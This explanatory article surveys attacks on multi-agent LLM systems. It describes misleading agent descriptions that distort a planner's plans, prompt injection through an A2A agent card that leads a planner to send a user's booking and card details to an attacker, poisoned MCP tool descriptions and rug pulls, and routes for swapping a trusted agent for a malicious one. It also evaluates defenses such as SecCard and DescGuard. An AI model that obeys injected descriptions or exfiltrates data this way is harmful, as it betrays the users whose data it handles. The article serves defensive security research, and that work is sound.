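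Some of the planning measures depend on judgment. Another model, Qwen3-Max, decided whether a subtask demanded needless effort, and it found needless effort in about 40% of subtasks even without an attack, so the researchers use these figures only to compare settings. They also had four models judge the same plans. All four found that the attacks moved the measures in the intended direction, but they disagreed about how far.

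### How precise are the results?

Yu and colleagues don't state how many tasks they used, but readers can work it out from the percentages. The success rates in the table all fit 51 tasks (84.31% is 43 out of 51, and 37.25% is 19 out of 51). The participation rates fit 53 (60.38% is 32 out of 53, and 3.77% is 2 out of 53). *Agent KB* (2025), a paper on reusing agents' past experience, lists 53 validation tasks at the easiest of GAIA's three levels, so the researchers probably used those and scored all but two of them for success.

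Each of the 51 tasks is worth about two percentage points. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual formula makes error bars too narrow on small benchmarks, and recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. The 95% Wilson interval is about 72–92% for the system without an attack and 25–51% under agent exclusion. These intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall.

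The smaller effects are less certain. Under planner prior misguidance, the system completed five fewer tasks. Suppose five tasks changed from success to failure and none changed from failure to success. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, all five would still go the same way one time in sixteen. The paper reports no repeated runs, which would have shown how much the score varies without an attack. The over-assignment figures are based on very few cases, because the number of plans that included the terminal agent rose from one to seven.

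The experiment also had no control with harmless added text of similar length. Extra text of any kind might distract a planner a little, but that is very unlikely to explain the changes in the plans, since one addition tripled the number of subtasks and another halved it. Success in the exclusion test also returned to 84.31% when the researchers ran the altered text through DescGuard, their filter for descriptions, before the planner saw it.

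### Other planners and another system

The researchers repeated three of the attacks (over-fragmentation, agent exclusion and overworking) with six models as the planner. Every model's plans changed in the intended direction. Agent exclusion cut the web agent's participation to zero or nearly zero with all six. The effects of the other two attacks varied more between models. Over-fragmentation added the most subtasks with GPT-5 and the fewest with Kimi-K2.5, while overworking had its largest effect on GPT-5-mini.

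GPT-5's result is surprising because web pages diverted it less often than any other model in the TRAP benchmark. A model that resists attempts to change its task may still follow advice on how to organise the task. But this test covered only the plans, so it doesn't show how many tasks each model would have failed.

Agent exclusion also worked when the workers had real descriptions from public marketplaces instead of the researchers' own. It reduced the web agent's participation from 52.83% to 3.77%.

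Another test used OWL, a multi-agent system with its own planner. The researchers left OWL's planning prompt unchanged and gave the system the same workers.

| Attack on OWL | Planning measure, before → after | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.63% |
| Over-fragmentation | subtasks per task: 3.76 → 5.30 | 62.00% |
| Agent exclusion | plans using the web agent: 62.75% → 24.00% | 46.00% |
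| Overworking | subtasks demanding needless effort: 40.10% → 50.00% | 60.78% |

Agent exclusion was again the most harmful attack, although OWL's planner still used the web agent in about a quarter of its plans. OWL completed about four fewer tasks under each of the other two attacks, a difference too small to rule out chance. OWL already split its tasks more finely than the AutoGen system did, so over-fragmentation may have done less harm there.

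### Four plans for one question

The paper includes the full plans for one GAIA question, which asks how many more layers the encoder of BERT base, a 2018 language model, has than the encoder in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. Without an attack, the planner produced three subtasks. The web agent looked up one number, then the other, and the reasoning agent subtracted them.

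The task was over-fragmented into seven subtasks. The web agent looked up both numbers in the original papers and confirmed each in a second source. The reasoning agent reconciled the sources and did the subtraction, which the Python agent then repeated.

Under agent exclusion, the plan had a single subtask, which required the reasoning agent to supply both numbers and their difference. That agent's description ruled out web access and retrieval, so it could rely only on what its model had learned in training. This might work for a famous pair of models, but it would fail for a hotel price or anything else that changes from day to day.

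Overworking kept the three subtasks but expanded their instructions. The web agent now had to search comprehensively, consult multiple sources and cross-check them to find two small numbers.

The database agent, whose description contained the added text, appears in none of the four plans. An investigator who examined every agent that worked on the question would find only honest agents following their instructions. To find the cause, the investigator would have to look at what the planner read, including the descriptions of agents it did not select.

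The tables don't show how often the planner gave the database agent work across all the tasks, so this one question is the clearest evidence that an unused agent can do harm. The agent's code was benign, so even when the planner did use the agent, the damage could only have come from its description.

The attack works only if the description reaches the planner. In the AutoGen system it always did, because the prompt for every task included all seven descriptions. In a large repository, the search step would seldom shortlist a database agent for a hotel booking. An attacker would have to write a description that matched many kinds of request, or be limited to disrupting tasks close to the agent's real function.

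### Cards that contain instructions

Yu and colleagues' attacks waste money and produce wrong answers, but they don't steal anything. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* shows how a card could cause a theft before the planner has assigned any work. Keysight, which sells network testing equipment, simulated an A2A system for booking hotels. Its planner had tools to fetch web pages, send data to a web address, run Python code and delegate a task to another agent.

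The attack proceeded as follows:

1. The planner's software fetched the cards of the remote agents and stored them, before any user had made a request. The description in the hotel agent's card contained malicious instructions.
2. A user asked for a booking and supplied a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details.
3. The software put the request, all the stored agent cards and the list of tools into one prompt, and asked the LLM which agent should handle the booking and what steps it required.
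4. The LLM's plan began by sending the full booking details to an address that the attacker controlled. Only then did it delegate the booking to the hotel agent.
5. The software carried out both steps. The first used an approved tool in a valid way, so the software had no obvious reason to stop it.

This is prompt injection through an agent card. The planner was not malicious, but it used its own tool to send the data before the remote agent had received a task. The booking then went ahead as usual, so the user might not have noticed anything.

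Keysight's article shows that the attack can work, but not how often. It gives no model name, number of trials or success rate, and it also advertises a product that simulates the attack. In this scenario, the malicious card belonged to the hotel agent that received the booking, so the agent's operator could have obtained many of the same details by handling the booking. An attacker would gain more if the card belonged to an agent with no part in the booking, such as a weather service. That seems possible, since the software put every stored card into the prompt, but Keysight doesn't describe such a test.

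Experiments on tools make it more plausible that an unused agent's description can do harm. In *Jumping the line* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits described the same weakness in MCP, where an application loads the descriptions of a server's tools as soon as it connects. It found that applications including Claude Desktop followed a malicious instruction in one tool's description while using other tools. MCP's rule that users must approve each tool call gave little protection, because the description had influenced the model before there was a call to approve. In *MCP-ITP* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues measured attacks in which the model never calls the poisoned tool but misuses a legitimate one. Success rates ranged from 7% on one small model to 84% on GPT-3.5. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues expect a similar weakness in any protocol where an LLM interprets descriptions written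 by strangers.

The harm a card can do also depends on what the planner can do. Keysight's planner could send data to any address on the web. The planner in the AutoGen experiment could only write plans, so it could not have sent the booking details itself, although a malicious card might still have led it to write a plan telling an honest agent to send them.

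## Can misleading descriptions be caught before the planner reads them?

The simplest defense would be to warn the planner about advertising. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested this idea on tools. All five models in the study preferred a tool whose description contained vague praise to one with a neutral description. A warning in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any request) helped only one of the five.

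Other defenses act on descriptions before the planner sees them. A filter can hold back suspicious descriptions, or a program can rewrite every description to include only what a planner needs.

### Judging cards with SecCard

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built SecCard, a filter that checks an agent card after the planner's software has fetched it and before the planner reads it. They began by sorting the ways a card can mislead into ten kinds:

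| Attacker's aim | Kind | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the choice | Indirect injection | gives the planner explicit instructions |
| | Ranking manipulation | exaggerates, cites unsupported figures or belittles rivals |
| | Evaluator manipulation | addresses the security filter and asks for a harmless verdict |
| Misrepresent abilities | Skill deception | lists skills that differ from what the agent does |
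| | Skill chaining | lists skills that look harmless alone but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | lists skills foreign to the agent's purpose, such as cryptocurrency transactions for a weather agent |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | disguises text with lookalike characters or unusual encodings |
| | Context pollution | buries harmful text in a mass of harmless text |
| | URL pivot | gives an address that leads somewhere unexpected |
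| | Metadata gaps | leaves fields missing, vague or contradictory |

The hotel agent that falsely claims to be right 99.8% of the time is an example of ranking manipulation. This kind is the closest to agent confusion through advertising alone, because the card contains no instructions.

SecCard examines a card in three layers:

1. **Format.** A program checks that the card has all eight required fields. This removes error pages and unrelated files, but an attacker can easily write a valid card.
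2. **Rules.** Another program converts lookalike characters to ordinary letters and searches for seven groups of warning signs: commands, superlatives and unsupported figures, sensitive actions such as transferring money, suspicious addresses, hidden characters, very long descriptions, and skills that have little in common with the agent's description. Each sign adds points. A card with 3 to 7 points counts as suspicious and one with 8 or more as malicious. This layer uses no LLM, so prompt injection can't affect it.
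3. **Judgment.** An LLM reads the card's text, enclosed in markers that identify it as untrusted, and calls the card benign, suspicious or malicious. This judge has no tools and no memory, so a card that manipulates it gains nothing beyond a wrong verdict.

The judge reads at most 6 KB of each card, which was enough for the full text of over 95% of the cards that the researchers found online. An attacker could put the harmful text after that point, where the planner might still read it. The rules add points for unusual length, but Guirao Aguilera and colleagues published detection rates only for the LLM judge. They also left it to each operator to decide how to combine the judge's verdict with the result from the rules, so nobody knows how well the whole of SecCard performs. (Cisco's *The Rise of Agent Networks* introduces another open-source scanner that checks agent cards.)

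### What did the deployed cards contain?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues surveyed the 36.1 million domains in a March 2026 web index. Two people independently labelled the 310 valid cards and agreed on 300. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or suspicious. After settling these by discussion, they had labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The malicious card advertised an agent for cryptocurrency and blockchain analysis. Most of its description was ordinary marketing, including a precise accuracy figure and a claim to support more protocols than anyone else in the industry. One sentence in the middle was an instruction for planners to recommend this agent first whenever someone wanted an agent of that type. It wasn't phrased as a command, and SecCard's rules rated the card only as suspicious. The LLM judges classified it as malicious.

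The two people read only the cards, so the label describes the text rather than the agent. The provider may have been running an honest service with a pushy advertisement. The card is good evidence that someone has tried to steer planners on the open web, but it isn't evidence of theft. Likewise, any of the 282 cards labelled benign could belong to an agent that misbehaves once it has a task.

### How many bad cards do LLM judges catch?

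One malicious card is too few to measure detection, so the researchers built two more collections. For the first, they drew 60 benign cards at random from the survey and made ten altered copies of each, one for each kind of manipulation. The collection therefore has 600 cards with planted attacks and 60 unaltered cards for comparison. For the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 260 synthetic cards. All are harmful, so this collection can't be used to measure false alarms.

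They tried nine LLMs as the judge. In the table, "untrusted" covers the 28 real cards that people had labelled suspicious or malicious.

| Judge | Planted attacks caught | False alarms, 60 unaltered cards | Synthetic attacks caught | Untrusted real cards caught | False alarms, 282 benign real cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 100.0% | 28.4% |
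| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100.0% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 15.0% | 73.8% | 85.7% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 26.7% | 63.5% | 96.4% | 44.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 56.8% | 26.7% | 42.7% | 100.0% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

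GPT-5.5 was the best judge overall, but some of its percentages come from very small counts. Its 1.7% false-alarm rate is one false alarm among 60 cards (95% Wilson interval about 0.3–9%), and the 89.3% is 25 of 28 cards (about 73–96%). Its false-alarm rates of 1.7% and 5.0% may therefore not really differ.

Chance doesn't explain the results for several other judges. Claude Opus 4.8 raised false alarms on 25.9% of the benign real cards, so it should have raised about 16 on a random draw of 60, but it raised three. Claude Haiku 4.5 should have raised about 27 but raised nine. The paper doesn't explain the gap, so the rates from all 282 cards are safer to rely on.

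Exaggeration was harder to detect than instructions. In the synthetic collection, all nine judges caught fewer cases of ranking manipulation than of indirect injection. The rate fell from 100% to 86% for GPT-5.5, from 97% to 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 97% to 31% for GPT-5.4-mini. This is bad news for anyone who wants to stop agent confusion, because an attacker can do without instructions. Tools have the same problem. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Spoofing the Toolbox*, optimised malicious tool descriptions to sound natural, and on one benchmark none of five detectors flagged more than 4.25% of them, while people found them about as unsuspicious as honest ones. (SecCard was not among the five.)

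All these figures measure detection. The researchers never tested the cards on a working planner, so some cards that a judge missed might not have fooled a planner.

### Why would most alarms be false?

A detector's usefulness also depends on how common bad cards are. Let b be the share of cards that are bad, r the share of bad cards that the judge catches, and f the share of good cards that it flags by mistake. Then:

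share of alarms that are genuine = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a repository holds 10,000 cards, of which 100 (1%) are bad. At GPT-5.5's rates on the real cards, the judge would catch about 89 of the bad cards (89.3%) and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 good ones (5.0%). Only about 15% of the 584 flagged cards would actually be bad.

In the survey, 64% of GPT-5.5's alarms were genuine, because 9% of the cards were untrusted. Most of the untrusted cards were suspicious rather than malicious. If only one card in 310 were bad, which was the share of malicious cards in the survey, about 5% of the alarms would be genuine.

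Whether this is acceptable depends on who handles the alarms. A repository's staff could review 584 cards much more easily than 10,000 and would find most of the bad ones. A planner that needs a hotel agent halfway through a booking has no staff to ask. If it rejected every flagged card, it would lose one in twenty honest agents with GPT-5.5 as the judge and almost half with Claude Haiku 4.5.

A detector with a low false-alarm rate on one kind of text may have a high one on another. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), the prompt-injection detector ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in one benchmark and 66.9% in another. A company that wants to filter agent cards would therefore have to test its judge on the kind of cards its planner receives.

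### Rewriting descriptions with DescGuard

A program that rewrites every description doesn't have to decide which ones are malicious. Yu and colleagues proposed such a program, DescGuard, in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes*. They compare a worker agent to a function in a software library, whose documentation tells a programmer how to call it. By this standard, an agent's description should cover four things:

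- its function, such as finding hotel rooms;
- its inputs, such as dates and the number of guests;
- its outputs, such as a list of rooms with prices;
- limits on its use, such as the need for a network connection.

DescGuard drops everything else, including any advice on how the planner should plan or how other agents should behave. It runs once, when someone registers the agent, and the planner only ever sees the rewritten text. The process has four steps:

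1. An ordinary program standardises the characters, deletes invisible ones and strips out leftover web markup.
2. An LLM removes emphasis, such as words in capitals, formatting marks and emphatic terms. It keeps only commas, periods and colons as punctuation, and leaves decisions about content to the next step.
3. An LLM extracts whatever belongs to the four fields. If a sentence mixes a fact about the agent with advice to the planner, it keeps only the fact. If the provider wrote nothing about a field, the field stays empty.
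4. An LLM restates the remaining text as plain facts about this one agent. A request that the caller supply a file path, for example, becomes an input requirement. Unlimited claims, such as an ability to handle any task, disappear altogether, because the LLM would have to guess at a narrower version.

After each of the last three steps, a separate LLM checks the result. If the result fails, the checker explains why and sends it back for another attempt. A description that keeps failing never reaches the planner. DescGuard also encloses the untrusted text in new random markers for every LLM call, so whoever wrote a description can't predict the markers and fake the end of the text.

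Suppose a hotel agent's description contains an explanation that the agent finds rooms in San Francisco for given dates and returns their prices, a recommendation to use it for all travel tasks, and a claim that the web agent is unreliable. DescGuard should keep the explanation and delete the rest. The claim about the web agent doesn't belong in a hotel agent's description whether it is an attack or an honest opinion, so DescGuard doesn't need to determine which it is.

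### What do marketplace descriptions contain?

Yu and colleagues also checked how well existing descriptions fit the four fields. They sampled 32,000 descriptions from three public marketplaces (OpenAI's GPT Store, Coze and Baidu's Wenxin) and used an LLM to classify their contents.

| | GPT Store | Coze | Wenxin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions sampled | 20,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| No function stated | 14.30% | 24.64% | 9.40% |
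| No inputs stated | 89.73% | 90.29% | 93.53% |
| No limits on use stated | 95.29% | 94.61% | 98.65% |
| None of the four fields | 13.79% | 24.14% | 9.22% |
| Content outside the four fields | 23.35% | 36.49% | 33.42% |

At least 74.82% of the descriptions on each marketplace also did not state the agent's outputs. Providers write these descriptions for people browsing a catalogue, who rarely need such details.

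The last row matters most for security. On every marketplace, at least 23.35% of descriptions contained something outside the four fields, from sweeping claims about the agent's abilities to remarks aimed at a planner. Most of this is presumably harmless, but it makes an attacker's text harder to spot. A filter that flagged every such description would flag roughly a quarter to a third of the market. DescGuard would delete only the extra content, so an honest provider affected by a mistake would lose a sentence but keep its place in the repository.

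Rewriting also has a drawback, as the row above shows. About 14% of the descriptions in the GPT Store and 24% of those on Coze contained none of the four fields. Because DescGuard adds no information, it would have nothing to pass on to the planner for these agents. Their providers would have to rewrite the descriptions before any planner could use the agents.

### How well does rewriting work?

The researchers tested DescGuard on three of their eight attacks, using the same tasks and altered description of the database agent as before. Without an attack, the system solved 84.31% of tasks.

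| Attack | Planning measure | No attack | Attack | Attack with DescGuard | Tasks solved: attack → with DescGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-fragmentation | subtasks per task | 2.00 | 6.30 | 2.19 | 68.63% → 86.27% |
| Agent exclusion | plans using the web agent | 60.38% | 3.77% | 56.60% | 37.25% → 84.31% |
| Overworking | subtasks demanding needless effort | 39.62% | 54.40% | 47.75% | 66.67% → 82.35% |

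With 51 tasks, all three success rates are within one task of the normal result. The plans recovered less under overworking, where DescGuard removed a little under half of the increase in needless effort. DescGuard did almost no harm when there was no attack, with the system solving 82.35% of tasks, which also differs from the normal result by one task. The plans also recovered when the workers had real marketplace descriptions. Under agent exclusion, for instance, the web agent's share of plans returned to 50.94%, close to the normal 52.83%.

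These results are strong, but the test favored DescGuard because the attacks worked by adding advice about planning and other agents, which is what DescGuard deletes. Yu and colleagues didn't test it against a malicious agent that tries to get itself chosen for the task. It might help there too, since ToolHijacker's malicious tool was seldom chosen without the persuasive part of its description. DescGuard would probably remove much of that part, although the attacker's agent would still reach the shortlist.

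### What happens when attackers know the defense?

An attacker who can obtain a copy of a defense can practise against it. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) measured this for a simpler kind of rewriting in *ToolTweak*. Their attack repeatedly revised a tool's name and description to make an LLM choose it over four equally suitable rivals. Random choice would select each of the five tools 20% of the time. As a defense, they had the LLM paraphrase all the descriptions in objective language, and then they let the attacker tune the text against the paraphrasing.

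| LLM | Attack, no defense | Attack with paraphrasing | Attack tuned against paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 81.6% | 48.6% | 59.7% |
| GPT-OSS | 73.6% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 50.7% | 32.7% | 44.8% |
| Gemini | 48.6% | 30.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 45.9% | 34.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.1 | 33.9% | 27.2% | 34.4% |

Paraphrasing weakened the attack on every model, but the attacker always recovered at least part of the loss, and all of it on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. Paraphrasing worked much better against a fixed, handwritten sales pitch, whose effect fell from 68.6% to 30.2% on DeepSeek. Part of the remaining bias may come from the tools' names, which the attacker could change but paraphrasing did not.

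DescGuard is stricter than this, because it deletes content that a paraphrase would keep. Another defense for tools, *VIGIL* (2026), falls between the two. It removes commands and false urgency from descriptions but keeps the information about what a tool does. How much success an attacker could regain by adapting to either defense is unknown. Yu and colleagues expect that someone with a public copy of DescGuard could write descriptions that survive it, or that inject instructions into the LLMs it relies on. They call it a best-effort measure and suggest placing a detector in front of it to reject obvious injections. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave the study of attackers who adapt to SecCard to future research.

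### Claims that are false but well written

Neither SecCard nor DescGuard checks whether a description is true. Suppose an attacker's hotel agent claims to cover every hotel in San Francisco but covers only those that pay the attacker. The claim is specific, concerns only the agent itself and describes its function, so DescGuard could well keep it. An LLM judge might flag the claim as unsupported, but it would have the same reason to flag an honest competitor's claim to cover 400 hotels, because it has no evidence about either claim.

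Testing an agent would provide some evidence of whether its description is accurate. Yu and colleagues suggest sending it trial tasks and adjusting the planner's view of it according to the results. For example, a tester could ask a hotel agent for rooms at a dozen hotels and see how many it finds. Such trials cover only the requests testers think of, and an agent built to misbehave under particular conditions could pass them all. Inspecting the code would reveal more, but callers can't see a remote A2A agent's code, and its provider can change that code after the tests.

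## How can a trusted agent be replaced by a malicious one?

Testing an agent before adopting it gives no protection if an attacker later replaces it. In the travel example, an attacker who wants customers' card numbers could hijack the payment agent that the planner already uses. The attacker could do this in at least six ways, and whether anyone notices depends largely on where the agent runs.

### Local and remote agents

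A local agent is a program on the user's own machine. A remote agent runs on someone else's server, and the user has only its web address. MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, can also be local or remote, and most of the evidence on replacement concerns these servers. According to Li and Gao, the configuration for a local server contains a command that launches it, while a remote server needs only an address.

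The user of a local agent can read its files, compare them with an earlier copy, or compute a digest, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of a file changes. The user of a remote agent cannot make these checks because they don't have the files.

Local agents are easier to inspect than remote ones, but they can do more damage. Claude Desktop, Cursor and similar applications run local MCP servers without a sandbox (a restricted environment) by default, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). A malicious replacement could therefore read any file the user can read, including stored passwords. A remote agent normally receives only what the planner sends it, although a payment agent's data includes card numbers.

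Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, takes publishers' code from GitHub and runs it on its own infrastructure, according to the security company GitGuardian. A user may be able to read the code on GitHub, but can't tell whether Smithery is running the same code.

### A new release from the publisher's account

An attacker can replace a trusted agent by using the account that publishes it to release a new version containing malicious code. The attacker may have stolen the account's password or access token, or may be the publisher, who behaved honestly until then. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes updates that add a backdoor while the server keeps working as usual.

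Some publishers have left their tokens in public view. Li and Gao searched 5,659 sample configurations on mcp.so, a directory of MCP servers, and found nine GitHub tokens, five of which still worked in July 2025. Some publishers had apparently misunderstood a template and pasted in their own tokens. Anyone who found a working token could have used it to change the code in that publisher's public projects.

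The agent looks the same to the planner as before, except perhaps for a higher version number. Many users get the new release without choosing to install it. For example, npx, a common launch command, fetches the newest version of a package every time it runs if the configuration specifies "latest".

Comparing the new files with the old ones before the new version runs would reveal the change. Reading the public source code might not be enough, because an attacker can leave it clean and add malicious code during the build process, which turns source code into the finished package. *MCP-38* also lists attacks on this process.

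### Changed code behind an unchanged card

If the payment agent is remote, an attacker who controls the provider's server can change the agent's code without publishing a release. The attacker could be the provider or someone who broke into the server. The agent card, including its version number, can stay the same, so the change is invisible to the planner.

Sometimes an agent's behavior is the only sign that it has become malicious. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* describes a hypothetical remote agent that detects anomalies in companies' computer systems. Once many companies rely on it, it begins to miss critical anomalies and raise false alarms. Testing the agent on tasks with known answers might reveal the change.

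Such trials wouldn't catch a payment agent that does its job but also copies card numbers. Customers might notice fraudulent charges later but would have trouble tracing them to one agent.

### A card replaced on its own domain

An A2A agent publishes its card at a fixed path on its domain, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, so whoever controls the domain can replace the card. An attacker could do this by breaking into the web server, changing the DNS records to point the domain to another machine, or registering the domain after its owner lets it expire.

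The most useful field for an attacker to change is probably the address where the agent accepts requests. The planner would then send the payment agent's tasks to the attacker's server, while the honest agent kept running unchanged. The attacker could also rewrite the description to get more tasks, but that would be easier to spot.

If an attacker takes over a legitimate agent's domain, the planner still sees a valid card in the usual place. The encrypted connection triggers no warning either, because certificate authorities generally issue a certificate to whoever controls the domain. Software that had saved the old card could detect the change, but someone would still have to check whether the provider had simply moved to a new server. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues include the takeover of a legitimate domain in their threat model, but don't report observing one.

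### A breach at the registry or host

An attacker who breaks into a registry or hosting service may be able to replace thousands of components at once. In June 2025, GitGuardian found a flaw that allowed this kind of break-in at Smithery, a hosting service. Each publisher's configuration specified the folder from which Smithery would build the server, but Smithery didn't check that the folder was inside the publisher's project. The researchers specified a folder outside the project and obtained a credential that Smithery kept on its build machine.

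Smithery used this credential to access stored software images, but it also gave control over the machines that ran the servers. An attacker could have used it to run code on any of more than 3,000 hosted servers. The researchers also recorded the traffic reaching one server and found a client's API key (a password for a paid service) in it. Smithery fixed the flaw within two days of their report, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

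Such an attack would leave the publishers' accounts and source code unchanged, and users would connect to the same addresses. Only the host could compare the running code with what the publishers had submitted, so the attack would be as hard for a caller to detect as changed code on a provider's own server.

### An abandoned name

An attacker may be able to replace an MCP server without breaking into anything if its publisher's account no longer exists. Li and Gao examined four MCP server directories and found that more than 99% of the listed servers were hosted on GitHub rather than in the directories themselves. They also found 1,379 dead links, 212 of which led to GitHub accounts that no longer existed. GitHub makes a deleted account's name available again after 90 days, so an attacker could then register the name, recreate the missing project and take over its directory listing.

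Another 304 listings were open to a variant of this attack. When a developer renames a GitHub account, GitHub redirects links from the old name to the new one, but it also lets other people register the old name. If an attacker registers it and creates a project with the same title as the original, the redirect stops and the old link leads to the attacker's code. This variant is more dangerous because the link works normally until the attack, so nobody has a reason to correct it.

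These figures count opportunities for attack, not actual attacks, and may be a little high. They add up results from four directories, so a server listed in two might count twice. Some of the deleted names may also still have been within the 90-day waiting period.

A user who already has a local copy is safe until their software fetches the files again. Comparing the new files with that copy would expose the replacement. A new user has no earlier copy to compare, but the GitHub account's creation date could be a clue, because it would be later than the date the server was listed in the directory.

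### A tool list that changes during a session

An attacker who controls an MCP server can change its tools while someone is using them. *Tools* (2026), part of the current Model Context Protocol specification, allows a server's list of tools to change. The model then receives new descriptions under the same names, with no sign that they differ from the ones the user approved.

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions from the protocol, so "session" now means only a stretch of work. Servers must state how long a copy of the list stays fresh, and the specification uses five minutes as an example. The list could therefore change between a user's hotel search and the payment.

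The protocol provides for a change notice, but a server sends it only to software that has subscribed, and the notice doesn't specify what changed. An attacker who controls the server can also withhold the notice. *ChainWatch* (2026) points out that the client (the part of an application that connects to servers) has no built-in way to detect a changed definition. To detect one, the application would have to save the approved list and compare each new list with it.

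The current rules forbid a server from changing its tool list between connections or in response to earlier requests, but a malicious server can ignore them. Even a server that follows the rules can vary the list according to the user's access rights. A security tester might therefore see harmless tools while a customer sees different ones.

Applications also respond differently to a notice that a server's tools have changed. *Add support for MCP tools/list_changed notification*, by Sørnes and Zubiaga, makes the code editor Zed reload its tools automatically. In *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users complain that Cursor ignores these notices during a session. They want to use the notices for legitimate purposes, such as offering more tools after a user logs in. Blocking every change would therefore break some legitimate servers.

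### The six routes compared

| Route | What the attacker needs | What the planner sees | What would reveal the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New release | the publisher's account | the same name, perhaps a higher version number | comparing the files with the previous release |
| Changed code, unchanged card | control of the provider's server | no difference | the agent's behavior, if it changes visibly |
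| Replaced card | control of the agent's domain | a valid card in the usual place | comparing the card with a saved copy |
| Breached registry or host | access to the service's own systems | the same names and addresses | the host's own check of the code it runs |
| Abandoned name | a deleted or renamed account's old name | the usual name and link | comparing the files with an earlier copy, or checking the account's age |
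| Changed tool list | control of the tool server | new descriptions under familiar names | comparing the list with the approved one |

A caller can detect four of these replacements only if their software saved details of the original agent to compare with the current one. If it recorded only that the user had approved an agent of that name, it cannot detect the change.

### Approving a name or approving contents

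Suppose a user reviews an agent with the name n and the contents c₀, which might be its files, its card or the command that launches it. Later the software finds contents c under some name and has to decide whether the user's approval still applies. If it remembers only the name, it accepts the agent whenever

name(c) = n

If it remembers the digest h of the contents, it accepts the agent only when

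h(c) = h(c₀)

The first rule lets an attacker change everything except the name, while the second requires a new approval for any change to the contents, even a harmless one.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in LLM, followed the first rule until July 2025. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed how an attacker could exploit this. The three work for the security company Check Point. Cursor reads a project's MCP configuration from a file that programmers often share with the rest of the project. Each entry in the file has a name and a command for Cursor to run. The attack had four steps:

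1. The attacker, who can edit the shared project, adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project. Cursor asks whether to allow the entry, and the colleague agrees.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name but replaces its command with a malicious one.
4. The colleague receives the updated project. Cursor recognises the name and runs the new command without asking, then runs it again every time the colleague opens the project.

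In their test, the researchers gained lasting remote control of the victim's machine. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10. Tenable, another security company, says nobody exploited it before its disclosure.

Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on July 29. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and confirmed the fix.

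The fix protects the entry but not the program it launches. The entry stays the same if its command fetches the latest version of a package and an attacker publishes a malicious release, or if it contains a web address and someone changes the code on that server. The check is also so strict that programmers have to approve every harmless edit by a colleague, and they may stop reading the prompts.

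### Rug pulls

In a rug pull attack, a component behaves well until people trust it and then turns malicious. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (2026) describes this as a serious threat to both MCP and A2A, because both protocols encourage discovering components and building lasting connections with them.

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 7, 2025) demonstrated a rug pull against a user's WhatsApp messages. The user's application was connected to a trusted MCP server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to an attacker's MCP server that offered a tool for getting a random fact of the day.

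When the user installed the attacker's server, the tool had a harmless description, and the user approved it. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description, with instructions to send the user's WhatsApp messages to the attacker's number instead and attach the chat history. The application didn't notify the user that the description had changed.

When the user next sent a message, the model followed the new description using the trusted WhatsApp server, without having to call the attacker's tool. Cursor asked the user to confirm the message, but the request looked almost normal. It showed an unfamiliar phone number as the recipient, and the user would have had to scroll far to the right to see the stolen chats.

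Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, showed that the attack could work but gave no success rate. It also noted that sandboxing the malicious server wouldn't have helped, because the attack relied on the model following the description.

Only the tool's description changed in this demonstration. The server's code contained the delayed switch from the start, so a digest of its program files would have been the same at both launches. Comparing the description with a saved copy would have revealed the attack. If a remote payment agent's code changes but its card stays the same, a digest of the code would reveal the change, but comparing cards would miss it. An application that compares only one kind of content can therefore miss attacks that change another.

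### Was the agent replaced, or was it malicious all along?

Invariant's server is a borderline case of agent hijacking as Ciancaglini and colleagues define it. The user approved a harmless description and later got a malicious one, but the server was already malicious when the user installed it.

*Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a similar server in a real campaign. Its two tools format and summarise text, and their descriptions stay harmless until a client has made three tool calls. The server then supplies instructions to look for passwords and other secrets. A brief test would probably end before the third call. A cloaked agent can also have hidden functions from the first day.

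If an attacker replaced an honest payment agent, the company can recover by returning to the last honest version, as long as it still has a copy or the provider can restore one. An agent that was malicious from the start has no honest version, and the company should also suspect everything the agent did before anyone noticed the change.

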